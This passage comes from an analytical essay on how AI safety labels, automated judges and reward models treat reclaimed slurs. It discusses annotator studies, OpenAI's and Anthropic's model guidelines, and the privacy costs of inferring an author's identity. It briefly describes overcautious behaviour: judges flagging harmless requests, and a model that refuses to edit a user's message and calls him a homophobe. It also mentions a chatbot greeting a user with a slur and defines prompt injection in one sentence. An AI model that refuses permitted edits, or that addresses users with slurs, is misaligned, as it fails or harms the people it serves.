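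Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches between automated judges and people in the safe situations, particularly for commercial models. The judges sometimes flagged requests as harmful even when given descriptions that had led most people to consider them safe. A developer who used these judges to label preference data would still get false positives, though probably fewer than without the descriptions.

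The much higher agreement in CASE-Bench doesn't prove that a full description works better than a definition. CASE-Bench used a different task and had far more people label each item. Its situations were also written to make a request clearly safe or unsafe, whereas a public post like Luis's falls somewhere in between. A fair comparison would give the same judges the same reclaimed slurs with a definition, then with the author's group, and then with a description of the speaker, audience and setting.

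In the choir example, the judge would learn from a definition that "queer" can be friendly, and the singer's identity would make a friendly meaning more likely. But the judges' preferences depended on whether the caption was for a private chat or a concert hall's public page, which the judge would learn only from a description of the setting.

More capable models can supply some missing context themselves. One tweet in IYKYK paraphrased lyrics from the song "Self" by the rapper Noname, and Perspective rated it as much more hateful than the annotators did. A model with knowledge of the song could recognise the words as lyrics. General knowledge would not be enough, however, to determine who will read the choir's caption.

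## When the speaker is an AI model

An AI model wrote the choir's caption, whereas people wrote the tweets and posts in most of the studies so far. When annotators judge a person's post, a better record could supply the missing facts about the speaker. A model has no ethnicity or sexual orientation, and it belongs to none of the groups that slurs target. Telling an annotator "the author is an AI model" therefore does less to settle whether a slur is harmful than "the author is gay" did for Dorn's annotators.

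The model also rarely knows who its user is. Someone who greets a chatbot with the -a form of the n-word might be a Black teenager, a white teenager who picked the word up from music, or a researcher running a test. The man in the café decides how to speak to one table of friends, but a model will tend to respond the same way to everyone who sends a similar greeting. If a million people sent a chatbot the same greeting and 95% of them enjoyed hearing the slur in return, it would still have used the slur with 50,000 people who didn't.

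### Could a model reclaim a slur?

Philosophers developed theories of reclamation for human speakers, but each can be applied to models. On Jeshion's account, a reclaimed slur has a second meaning fixed by convention. A model can follow a convention, so it can write about "queer cinema" as any outsider can. But by convention, only the in-group can use the n-word with its friendly meaning, so a model cannot. Ritchie's hidden "we" also excludes a model, unless it could become an insider as trusted outsiders sometimes do, and it is hard to see what it would share with the group. For Anderson and Lepore, a model would need an exemption from the prohibition on the slur, and it lacks the usual ground for one.

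Bianchi's and Cepollaro's accounts more easily allow for a model using a slur in a reclaimed way, because they depend on whether listeners believe that the speaker rejects the insult. A user might believe this of a chatbot whose developer forbids bigotry. But people disagree about whether models have attitudes at all, and a listener who thinks they have none can't hear the word as a mockery of bigots. On Cepollaro's account, credibility also comes from a track record with particular listeners, which a chatbot doesn't have when it first talks to a stranger.

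The most plausible exception comes from Anderson's communities of practice. Suppose Luis and his five friends add a chatbot to their group chat and, after months of their usual banter, ask it to join in. Because the friends have invited the model into their own practice and it can use the whole chat history, the f-word could be friendly by the group's standards. But the model would be borrowing a use that the friends established, and one of them might still dislike hearing it from a machine.

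### Who is speaking in five kinds of request

On most of these accounts, a model speaking for itself can't use the n-word or the f-word in the reclaimed sense. But users often want a slur in a reply for other reasons, and in many of those cases the model isn't speaking for itself.

Goffman's "Footing" divides both speaker and hearer into more specific roles. On the speaker's side, the *animator* produces the words, the *author* chooses them, and the *principal* is the person whose position they express. A press secretary who reads out a speechwriter's text for a president is only the animator. Someone who posts a tweet usually fills all three roles. A model is always the animator of its reply, but who fills the other two roles depends on the request.

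| Request | Who chose the slur | Whose attitude it conveys | What the user loses if the model omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the word's history | The model | Nobody's, since the model only mentions it | Little, if the user knows which word it is |
| Translate or quote a text | The original writer | The original writer's | Accuracy, and perhaps evidence |
| Write dialogue for a character | The model, or the user who asked for it | The character's | Realism |
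| Edit the user's own message | The user | The user's | Control over their own words |
| Address the user with the slur | The model, perhaps at the user's request | The model's, if anyone's | Very little |

When answering a question about history, the model can often write "the f-word" and explain everything else in full. But in a translation, replacing a slur can hide information the reader needs. For example, a gay man might receive a threatening message that calls him a slur in a language he can't read. If the translation turns the slur into "idiot", it hides the sign that someone is threatening him because he is gay, which he may need to tell the police.

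A novelist might ask a model for one scene in which two gay friends trade the f-word and another in which a stranger shouts it at them. The word is friendly in the first scene and hateful in the second, and we can't infer from either what the novelist or the model thinks of gay people. But someone could also ask for "dialogue" intending to send it to a classmate, and the model's reply could be identical.

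Suppose Luis asks a chatbot to fix the punctuation in his message about the ice. He chose the f-word himself, and he will send the message under his own name to friends who know what he means. If the model changes it to "guys", it changes how he talks to them. A model comes close to filling all of Goffman's roles only when it addresses its user with a slur, and in that case the user loses the least if the model uses a different word.

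A label that records only whether a reply contains a slur treats all of these cases alike. A judge using that label would prefer the softened translation to the faithful one, and would also prefer the history without the word, the blander dialogue and the altered message to Luis's friends. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to penalise the word in all five situations, although the objection to it is strong mainly in the last. The label would also miss harmful replies that contain no slur, such as one that refuses to edit Luis's message and calls him a homophobe.

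### Models that talk like their users

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to a chatbot that matches the way they talk. The participants were 498 Black Americans who spoke AAE and 487 LGBTQ+ people who used queer slang. Each watched two short videos, then answered hard questions about easily missed details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An "LLM agent" offered a suggestion for each question, and participants chose whether to use it or work out the answer themselves. For one video the agent wrote in standard American English, and for the other it wrote in AAE or queer slang.

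The researchers prepared the agents' phrases in advance with GPT-4 rather than using live chatbots. They used examples of AAE for one group and imitations of drag performers and other queer celebrities for the other. They kept only phrases that at least four out of five checkers recognised as the intended variety. Their statistical comparisons cover the roughly 400 people in each group who also recognised that variety during the experiment.

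The table shows which agent scored higher on each measure. The numbers are effect sizes in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Reliance is the share of suggestions participants accepted, and social presence is the feeling of connection with the agent.

| | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Standard English (0.12) | No significant difference |
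| Trust | Standard English (0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Standard English (0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | AAE (0.21) | Queer slang (0.25) |
| Social presence | No significant difference | Queer slang (0.23) |
| Overall preference | Standard English (0.44) | No significant difference |

Basoah and colleagues had expected people to prefer the agent that shared their way of speaking and to rely on it more. AAE speakers instead preferred the standard English agent and relied on it more. Speakers of queer slang had mixed reactions to the slang agent, which they found better company but also more frustrating. The researchers write in their abstract that both groups relied more on the standard English agent, but the difference was not statistically significant among speakers of queer slang (p = 0.09).

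Comments varied a good deal within each group. One user of queer slang wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!", while another thought the agent was mocking LGBTQ people. One AAE speaker said the agent's answers "felt more like me talking", but another thought that its AAE sounded like a joke.

Basoah and colleagues suggest that AAE speakers saw the imitation as an intrusion into Black culture. People often tie the right to use such a variety to identifying with the group that speaks it, and the researchers argue that a model can't identify with a group because it isn't a person. Some comments support that explanation, including one from a participant who disliked the idea of an AI using AAE, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. But the researchers tagged only 1.4% of AAE speakers' comments as calling the AAE agent disrespectful, compared with 5.3% of the comments about the queer slang agent.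 They tagged far more of the AAE speakers' comments as describing the standard English agent as easy to understand (15.6%) or formal (11.6%). Many participants may simply have wanted a quiz assistant to sound formal.

The design may also have made the AAE agent seem odd. The questions were in standard English, so the agent switched to AAE without anyone having used it first. Each exchange was a single suggestion, so a more casual conversation had no time to develop. To explain why the groups differed, the researchers point out that people often learn AAE at home as children but pick up queer slang later. The source of the slang might also matter, since drag performers' public style is meant to entertain, though the study didn't test this.

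The experiment studied dialect and slang, not slurs, so it doesn't show how people would react to a chatbot that used the n-word or the f-word. But it weakens the argument that a model should be allowed to use these words because users welcome a model that speaks as they do. If AAE speakers tend to prefer standard English from a quiz assistant, a developer can't infer from a user's AAE that the user would welcome a slur.

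### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks its instructions by how easily others can override them. Developers and users cannot override a "root" rule, but a user's tone may be enough to override a "guideline". The details here come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI has revised the document twice since then. Its *Model Release Notes* list changes that mostly concern teenagers and how models handle false premises, along with small edits, but no change to the rule on hateful content.

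Swearing and slurs are at opposite ends of this ranking. Swearing comes under a guideline, and in one of OpenAI's examples the model agrees to write rap lyrics about cats with a swear word in every line. Slurs come under a root rule against hateful content targeting protected groups, which "includes slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes". This distinction could help avoid one mistake made by the classifiers that Sap's team studied, which often treated ordinary swearing in AAE as offensive.

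The root rule is less clear about reclaimed uses. A model could write Luis's message for him if a slur is hateful only when it targets or demeans someone, but not if every slur counts as hateful. OpenAI makes an exception for references to hateful content in "critical, analytical, or otherwise educational contexts". That covers the history of a word but doesn't clearly cover the novelist's scenes. The rule on hateful content doesn't name artistic contexts as an exception, though OpenAI's rule on erotica and gore does.

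Under another root rule, a model should agree to limited requests to translate, summarise or correct text the user supplied, even if it would not normally write such text, provided it adds no new disallowed content. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the text gains little power to do harm. The model can therefore translate the threat and fix Luis's punctuation. If he asked for a funnier version, it could presumably keep his slur but not add another. This test is practical for reclaimed slurs because the conversation shows who supplied the word but usually not which groups the user belongs to.

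OpenAI also sets a default audience for its models' replies, which should normally be polite enough for a user to show to a coworker, teacher or doctor. A user who opens with "yooooooooo" can get a casual reply, but the root rules still apply. In one example, a professor asks for a roast, and the model jokes about his height and hair. Under the same rules, a drag queen who asked a chatbot to "read" her could expect insults about her wig, but not about being gay.

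OpenAI's closest example involving a user's stated identity is about politics. A man says he is a 41-year-old father of two daughters and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. OpenAI wants the model to give him general arguments rather than tailored ones, because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they hoped to manipulate. The same reasoning counts against allowing a slur whenever a user says he is gay, though a false claim might do less damage there than in political persuasion. OpenAI also discourages guessing a user's identity. In another example, a model sees a user in traditional clothes and suggests recipes from the culture it infers, which OpenAI calls "presumptuous and potentially offensive". Guessing from someone's AAE that they are Black and would like to hear the n-word seems at least as presumptuous.

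Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, relies more on explanation. Anthropic gives reasons for most of what it asks of Claude and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. The constitution discusses missing context in general terms, attributing most foreseeable failures of AI models to a few causes, including limited knowledge of "the context in which they're being deployed". Anthropic may also provide guidelines on specific issues, which often supply "context that Claude doesn't have by default".

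Anthropic distinguishes users from operators, the businesses that build products on its models. The operator of a website for drag performers, for example, could tell the model who the site's readers are and how they talk. A developer using OpenAI's models could provide the same facts but can't switch off the root rule, so the facts could affect only how the model interprets that rule.

A model that weighs reasons could recognise that the novelist's scene between friends demeans nobody. It could also treat a user's statement that he is gay as evidence, though not as proof. However, its decisions would be harder to predict, and two users with the same request might get different answers. A model that follows a fixed rule would be more consistent, but it would also repeat the same mistakes wherever the rule is wrong.

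Both documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

### A harmful prompt and a harmful reply

These rules mostly concern what a model writes, but many safety datasets label what the user asked. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of label. In its example, two models receive the same harmful prompt, in which a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers other help, while the other starts listing the steps, so only the second reply is harmful.

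The researchers took 6,000 labelled prompts from four public sources and collected replies from seven open-weight models. An AI judge then labelled each reply by whether it complied with a malicious intent. Across the 41,944 prompt-reply pairs, the two labels matched only 50.46% of the time, with a kappa of 0.06. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.7% of the replies were judged harmful, and most mismatches were safe replies to prompts labelled malicious.

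The low agreement is partly because "malicious" covers two kinds of prompt. Only 520 of the 3,178 malicious prompts came from a collection of plainly harmful requests. The others were *prompt injections*, texts designed to make a model ignore its instructions, which needn't ask for anything dangerous. The differences between models are better evidence that a prompt can't determine whether the reply will be harmful. Of the prompts, 509 got a harmful reply from at least one of the seven models, but only 18 got one from all seven.

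Mishra and colleagues didn't study slurs, but slurs can produce every combination of the two labels:

| | Harmless reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompt** | A user asks about a slur that someone shouted at him, and the model explains it | A user says hello in AAE, and the model answers with the n-word |
| **Harmful prompt** | A user asks for taunts about a gay classmate, and the model offers jokes that put nobody down | The model writes the taunts |

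A filter that looks for slurs in prompts would block the question from the man who wants to understand what someone shouted at him. It would let through the greeting in AAE, where the harm is in the model's reply. This study's reply label could also miss that harm, because it was based on whether the reply complied with a malicious intent, and a user who is only saying hello has no such intent.

Preference data avoids part of this problem because the judge compares two replies to the same prompt. But prompt labels can still affect which question the judge answers. Anthropic split the work between helpfulness and harmlessness judges. If a developer did the same but used a filter to assign the prompts, Luis's request to fix his punctuation would go to the harmlessness judges because it contains the f-word. They would choose the less harmful reply, although Luis only wanted the better edit.

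## Ways to record context in the labels, and what they cost

Luis's request would be much easier to judge with a note saying that he is gay and is writing to five gay friends. A developer can write such a note for every text before anyone judges it, and store it with the judgment. In training, the note becomes part of the prompt, so a reward model can learn to score the friend's greeting in the café differently from the stranger's.

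In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) use a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen to explain why such notes are needed. A value judgment is *basic* if it applies in all conceivable circumstances and *non-basic* otherwise. They think many preference comparisons, perhaps most, require non-basic judgments. For example, the better reply to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor.

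Someone has to supply the note, though. A platform may know who posted something and who can see it, but a developer comparing two draft captions has to ask the user or make up a setting. A label based on a made-up setting is usable for that setting but doesn't show how often it occurs. A guess about a real author can be wrong, as the notes about likely race in Sap's experiment could be. No note is complete, either, since one like "a gay man to his gay friends" leaves out bystanders who might overhear, such as a waiter.

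### One label for each context

A developer who doesn't know who wrote a text can collect a judgment for each possible kind of author, as Dorn's and Chance's teams did. Each text then enters the training data twice, with different notes about the author and sometimes opposite labels. When the labels differ, a model can't fit both from the slur alone, so it has to use the note.

Each kind of context added to the labels multiplies the number of judgments needed. Dorn and colleagues combined templates and slurs to make 872 sentences. Two annotators judging each sentence for two possible authors make about 3,500 judgments. Also distinguishing between a private chat, a public page and a forum of strangers would have raised the total to about 10,500.

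Many of those verdicts would be redundant, because most individual answers in IYKYK stayed the same whoever was speaking. A developer could first ask the annotator whether any change of speaker or audience would alter the verdict, and collect separate labels only if the answer is yes. But the finished system will still need a way to determine or estimate which label applies to a new post.

### Giving the reward model the context

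An ordinary reward model calculates r(prompt, reply). Pitis and colleagues study models that calculate r(prompt, reply, context), which splits the task into finding the context and scoring the reply in that context. They show that the error in a predicted score gap is never larger than the sum of two parts:

error ≤ (error when given the true context) + (difference between the model's predictions for the true and assumed contexts)

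In the choir example, the true gap between "Queers on tour" and "Friends on tour" was +1.39 for the private chat and −2.20 for the public page. Suppose a model has learned gaps of +1.20 and −2.00. For a private caption, its error is 0.19 if it uses the right setting and 3.39 if it uses the public one, and 3.20 of that larger error comes from the wrong setting. Pitis and colleagues therefore suggest that when a model already predicts well within each context, annotators' time may be better spent specifying contexts than ranking more replies to ambiguous prompts.

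To test whether models use context, the researchers built a dataset in which every preference reverses when the context changes. In one example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A reply about vitamins and history is better if the essay is for a nutrition class, while one about sales is better if it is for a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, and human checkers agreed with at least 95% of a small sample of its labels. The researchers then retrained a small reward model on this dataset and another one.

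The table shows how often the model picked the preferred reply before and after retraining. Multifaceted Bench is another team's synthetic dataset, and Chatbot Arena contains real people's choices.

| Test | Before: no context | Before: with context | After: no context | After: with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own scenarios | 51.0% | 74.9% | 51.1% | 96.2% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 51.6% | 67.9% | 51.7% | 78.7% |
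| Chatbot Arena, context guessed by GPT-4 | 77.6% | 79.3% | 77.2% | 78.1% |

Retraining helped a great deal when the context was known and decisive. In the Chatbot Arena data, nobody had recorded the context, so GPT-4 inferred it from the prompt and replies. Adding this inferred context raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Accuracy rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 was also given the reply the person had chosen, but a context written that way partly reveals the answer.

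A model can also fail to use the context it receives. In another test, the researchers told models to give poor replies higher ratings. Ratings that followed this instruction would mostly conflict with people's ordinary preferences, but on Chatbot Arena the retrained model's ratings still matched those preferences 51.8% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo's matched them 39.3% of the time. Current models probably follow such instructions better.

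The same context can also apply to many prompts. The researchers invented five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo choose replies as each user would, and then inferred the profiles from those choices. The retrained model matched 52.8% of the choices with no profile. With a profile inferred from 32 choices, it matched 76.2%, close to the 80.3% it matched with the true profile.

A user profile suits lasting facts, such as education, but wouldn't show whether today's caption is for the choir's chat or the concert hall's page. A profile inferred from someone's choices could also reveal that they are gay, even if they haven't told anyone. The dataset is synthetic and mostly English, and the study didn't test slurs.

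### Keeping the spread of labels

Developers can also keep annotators' disagreement in the data by training on the share of annotators who gave each answer, known as a *soft label*, instead of the majority's answer. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two approaches for classifying ambiguous photographs, judging the politeness of texts, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers trained on soft labels were about as accurate as those trained on majority answers on two datasets and more accurate on the third (55.3% compared with 51.8%).

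Their predictions also matched the spread of human answers more closely. The researchers report an average improvement of 32%, but the figures for the three datasets are 32%, 16% and 13%, which average about 20%. They recommend collecting several labels per item for safety and toxicity too, and acknowledge that this usually costs more. The method doesn't need a hundred annotators per item, since the politeness data had only 6.7.

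Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, a model should be trained to predict the spread of their answers. With reclaimed slurs, however, annotators may disagree only because they lack context, as in a six-to-four split over the café greeting. A classifier that learned to answer "60% harmful" would then match the annotators' split but be wrong about both speakers.

Soft labels lose information in an ordinary reward model, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. The Bradley–Terry formula can represent disagreement only by moving two scores closer together, so a caption that sharply divides judges looks like one that hardly anyone cares about. They use a model that gives each reply an average score r and a spread s:

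P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution. Comparisons alone can't determine both r and s, because doubling every r and every s leaves every probability unchanged.

Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels to individual replies, one for whether the reply clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. If 69% of judges think a reply clears the low bar and 31% think it clears the high one, its average is midway between the bars and its spread equals the distance between them. If the figures were 98% and 2%, the average would be the same but the spread would be a quarter as large.

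The method improved reward models on four datasets with divided votes. Existing datasets lack these extra labels, so the researchers generated them with other reward models and AI judges. If those judges aren't given the setting where a caption will appear, their labels can't reflect it. An average and a spread describe a single cluster of opinion, but opinion on "Queers on tour" forms two. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested one model that assigns a probability to each of several score levels. It could represent both clusters, but it couldn't identify which one belonged to the private chat.

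### Recording intent

Annotators can also write down what they think a user is trying to do. For *AIMS*, a dataset described in *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), six university students read 1,275 prompts for which earlier classifiers had given uncertain results. For each one, they wrote a sentence about the user's intent and judged how harmful the prompt was. The median annotation took 57 seconds, so recording intent is fairly quick.

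The researchers trained safety classifiers to state the user's intent before giving a verdict. In the most successful version, the classifier earned a reward only if its verdict was right, and the size of the reward depended on how well its stated intent matched the student's. Its average F1 on five safety tests was 0.836, compared with 0.818 when the reward ignored the match.

Another comparison kept the prompts and the training method fixed. The average was 0.800 with the original dataset's labels, 0.811 with the students' labels, and 0.822 with the students' labels and intents. About half of the improvement therefore came from relabeling the prompts and half from recording intent.

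Intent is close to the speaker's attitude, which Bianchi and Cepollaro consider decisive, but the students had to infer it from the prompt alone. One prompt asked, "What is an insult for someone with a hairy back?" The student recorded the intent as getting ways to insult someone and marked the prompt completely harmful, though the user might have been a comedian with a hairy back. Writing down the intent lets a reviewer see and challenge this guess, but doesn't make it more accurate. After the researchers reduced the harm ratings to "safe" and "harmful", the students' agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.55).

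A correct statement of intent may not change the verdict either. In a few cases, a simpler classifier produced nearly the same description of intent as the best one but labeled a harmless prompt harmful, apparently because of an alarming word. A slur could easily have the same effect. A statement of intent also leaves out the audience, which was the difficulty with Luis's public post.

### Deciding when the author is unknown

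Suppose a system has good labels for both kinds of author but doesn't know who wrote a post. Let p be the probability that the author is in the in-group. Using the rates from QueerReclaimLex, the chance that annotators would judge the post harmful is:

expected harm = 0.155p + 0.824(1 − p)

The system can err by flagging a harmless post or by missing a harmful one. If the two errors are equally bad, it should flag a post when expected harm is above one half, which happens when p is below about 0.48. If a wrong flag is twice as bad as a miss, expected harm has to be above two-thirds, so p has to be below about 0.24. In general, if a wrong flag is c times as bad as a miss, the threshold for expected harm is c/(1 + c).

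The two rates come from one curated set of sentences, so these thresholds only illustrate the method. The next table adds thresholds based on the shares of posts that IYKYK's annotators wanted a model to report.

| Cost of a wrong flag | QueerReclaimLex | F-word in IYKYK | N-word in IYKYK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the cost of a miss | Flag if p is below 0.73 | Below 0.84 | Below 0.69 |
| Same as a miss | Below 0.48 | Below 0.22 | Below 0.13 |
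| Twice the cost of a miss | Below 0.24 | Never | Never |

"Never" means the system shouldn't flag a post on this evidence even if it is certain that the author is an outsider, because the annotators wanted to report only a little over half of outsiders' posts. A real system would also use the rest of the post, and would need separate rates for insults, quotations and greetings.

We can use the same numbers to estimate how much knowing the author's group reduces errors. Suppose half of authors are in the in-group and the two errors are equally bad. With no information about individual authors, p is 0.5 for everyone, so the system flags nothing and misjudges 49% of posts. If it knew every author's group, it would misjudge 17%. If it guessed the group correctly 75% of the time, it would misjudge 33%, achieving roughly half of that improvement.

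But predicting the author's group also shifts errors onto in-group authors. The system without group information never wrongly flags their posts, whereas the one that predicts group would misclassify a quarter of in-group authors as outsiders and flag what they wrote. Since 84.5% of in-group posts are harmless, it would wrongly flag about 21% of all in-group posts, if its mistakes were unrelated to the posts' content.

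### Guessing identity from a profile

The MultiPRIDE competition tested whether information about a post's author helps in practice. Ferrando and colleagues recruited 165 native speakers to label the posts and tried to balance the labelers by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+. An earlier Italian competition had found large benefits from contextual information, but in MultiPRIDE authors' biographies hurt more often than they helped.

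Tedeschini and Fasulo entered the system that estimates whether an author is LGBTQ+. It works in three steps:

1. A large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reads a tweet and its author's biography and answers 1 if it thinks the author belongs to the LGBT community and 0 if not.
2. A smaller model learns to reproduce these answers.
3. The system combines what this model has learned with a second model trained to recognise reclaimed slurs, and learns how much weight to give each model for each post.

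DeepSeek classified about 40% of the Italian examples and 41% of the Spanish ones as coming from LGBT authors. The smaller model matched DeepSeek's answers 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish. Nobody checked DeepSeek's guesses against what the authors said about themselves, so neither model's accuracy is known.

The extra work didn't improve the results. In the researchers' own tests, the system's macro-F1 was 0.88 in Italian, compared with 0.90 for a simpler model that read the same tweets and biographies. In Spanish it was 0.64, compared with 0.67. Neither difference was statistically significant. The system didn't beat the organisers' baseline on the official test either.

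Some of its mistakes were serious. For example, it classified a slur for gay people as reclaimed in an Italian tweet whose author hoped the coronavirus would clear them out. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that the signal about the author may have outweighed the hostile text, although they can't confirm this.

They acknowledge concerns about privacy, consent, stereotyping and misclassification. They say they used the guesses only to train the system, don't claim to identify anyone, and report no results about individual users. But they asked DeepSeek to decide whether each user belongs to the LGBT community, partly from the way the user writes, which invites stereotyping. It could misclassify a straight man who writes like a drag queen or a gay man who writes plainly. In one of their examples of a reclaimed tweet, the user's biography gives only a profession and a Colombian city.

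### Privacy and false claims

A system that stores its guesses creates a list of people who are probably gay. In a country that punishes gay people, a leak of that list could do far more harm than wrongly removing a post. People listed by mistake would also be in danger, since the police might not care how accurate the classifier was. Using the guess once and deleting it would reduce this risk, but the person who wrote the post still wouldn't have agreed to the guess.

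Asking users who they are avoids the guesswork but allows them to lie. Under the QueerReclaimLex rates, a few false claims wouldn't matter much. If one in ten people who say they are gay is lying, p is 0.9 and expected harm is about 22%. If wrongly flagging a harmless post is as bad as missing a harmful one, more than half of the claims would have to be false before the system should flag these users' posts. But this assumes that liars' posts are no worse than other outsiders' posts, and someone who lies to get a slur past a filter may well be more hostile than average.

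If saying "I'm gay" makes a flag less likely, honest users who keep quiet about their sexuality could also lose out. Peter, who has told hardly anyone that he is gay, would have to come out to a company to get the same treatment as John.

Developers can record some useful facts without recording anyone's identity, such as that a message is for a private chat of five people, or that the user supplied the slur and asked only for punctuation. Users can lie about these things too, but an honest answer reveals much less about them. Since the audience was also the deciding fact for the choir's caption, developers should record such facts first and include identity only when a user volunteers it.

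### One rule for everyone

Given these drawbacks, a developer might prefer a rule that ignores context, such as never producing the n-word or the f-word. Users would know what to expect, and the developer could test the rule easily. Two people who sent the same request would get the same answer whatever their race or sexuality. Nobody would have to reveal their identity, and nobody would gain anything by lying about it. These are strong advantages, especially when a model addresses a user in its own voice.

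But a rule that ignores context still relies on somebody's norms. Banning a slur treats every speaker as an outsider and would misjudge 84.5% of in-group posts in QueerReclaimLex. Allowing it everywhere would misjudge most posts by outsiders, because it treats every speaker as a member of the group. Dorn and colleagues found that language models already seemed to judge posts as if outsiders had written them, though nobody had given them such a rule. Pitis and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever developers train on non-basic judgments, because the annotators' unstated assumptions may become part of the model.

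Banning the -a form of the n-word for everyone would also restrict one group far more often than another. In the tweets that Davidson's team studied, the word was about 15 times as common among people who mostly wrote in AAE as among people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English.

The ban has to be justified separately for each kind of request. A defender could accept all this and still reasonably argue that hearing a slur from a bigot is so much worse than losing a friendly use of it that the ban is justified, and some members of the targeted groups would agree. That argument is fairly convincing when a chatbot greets a stranger, but much weaker when Luis asks it to correct the punctuation in a message to his friends.
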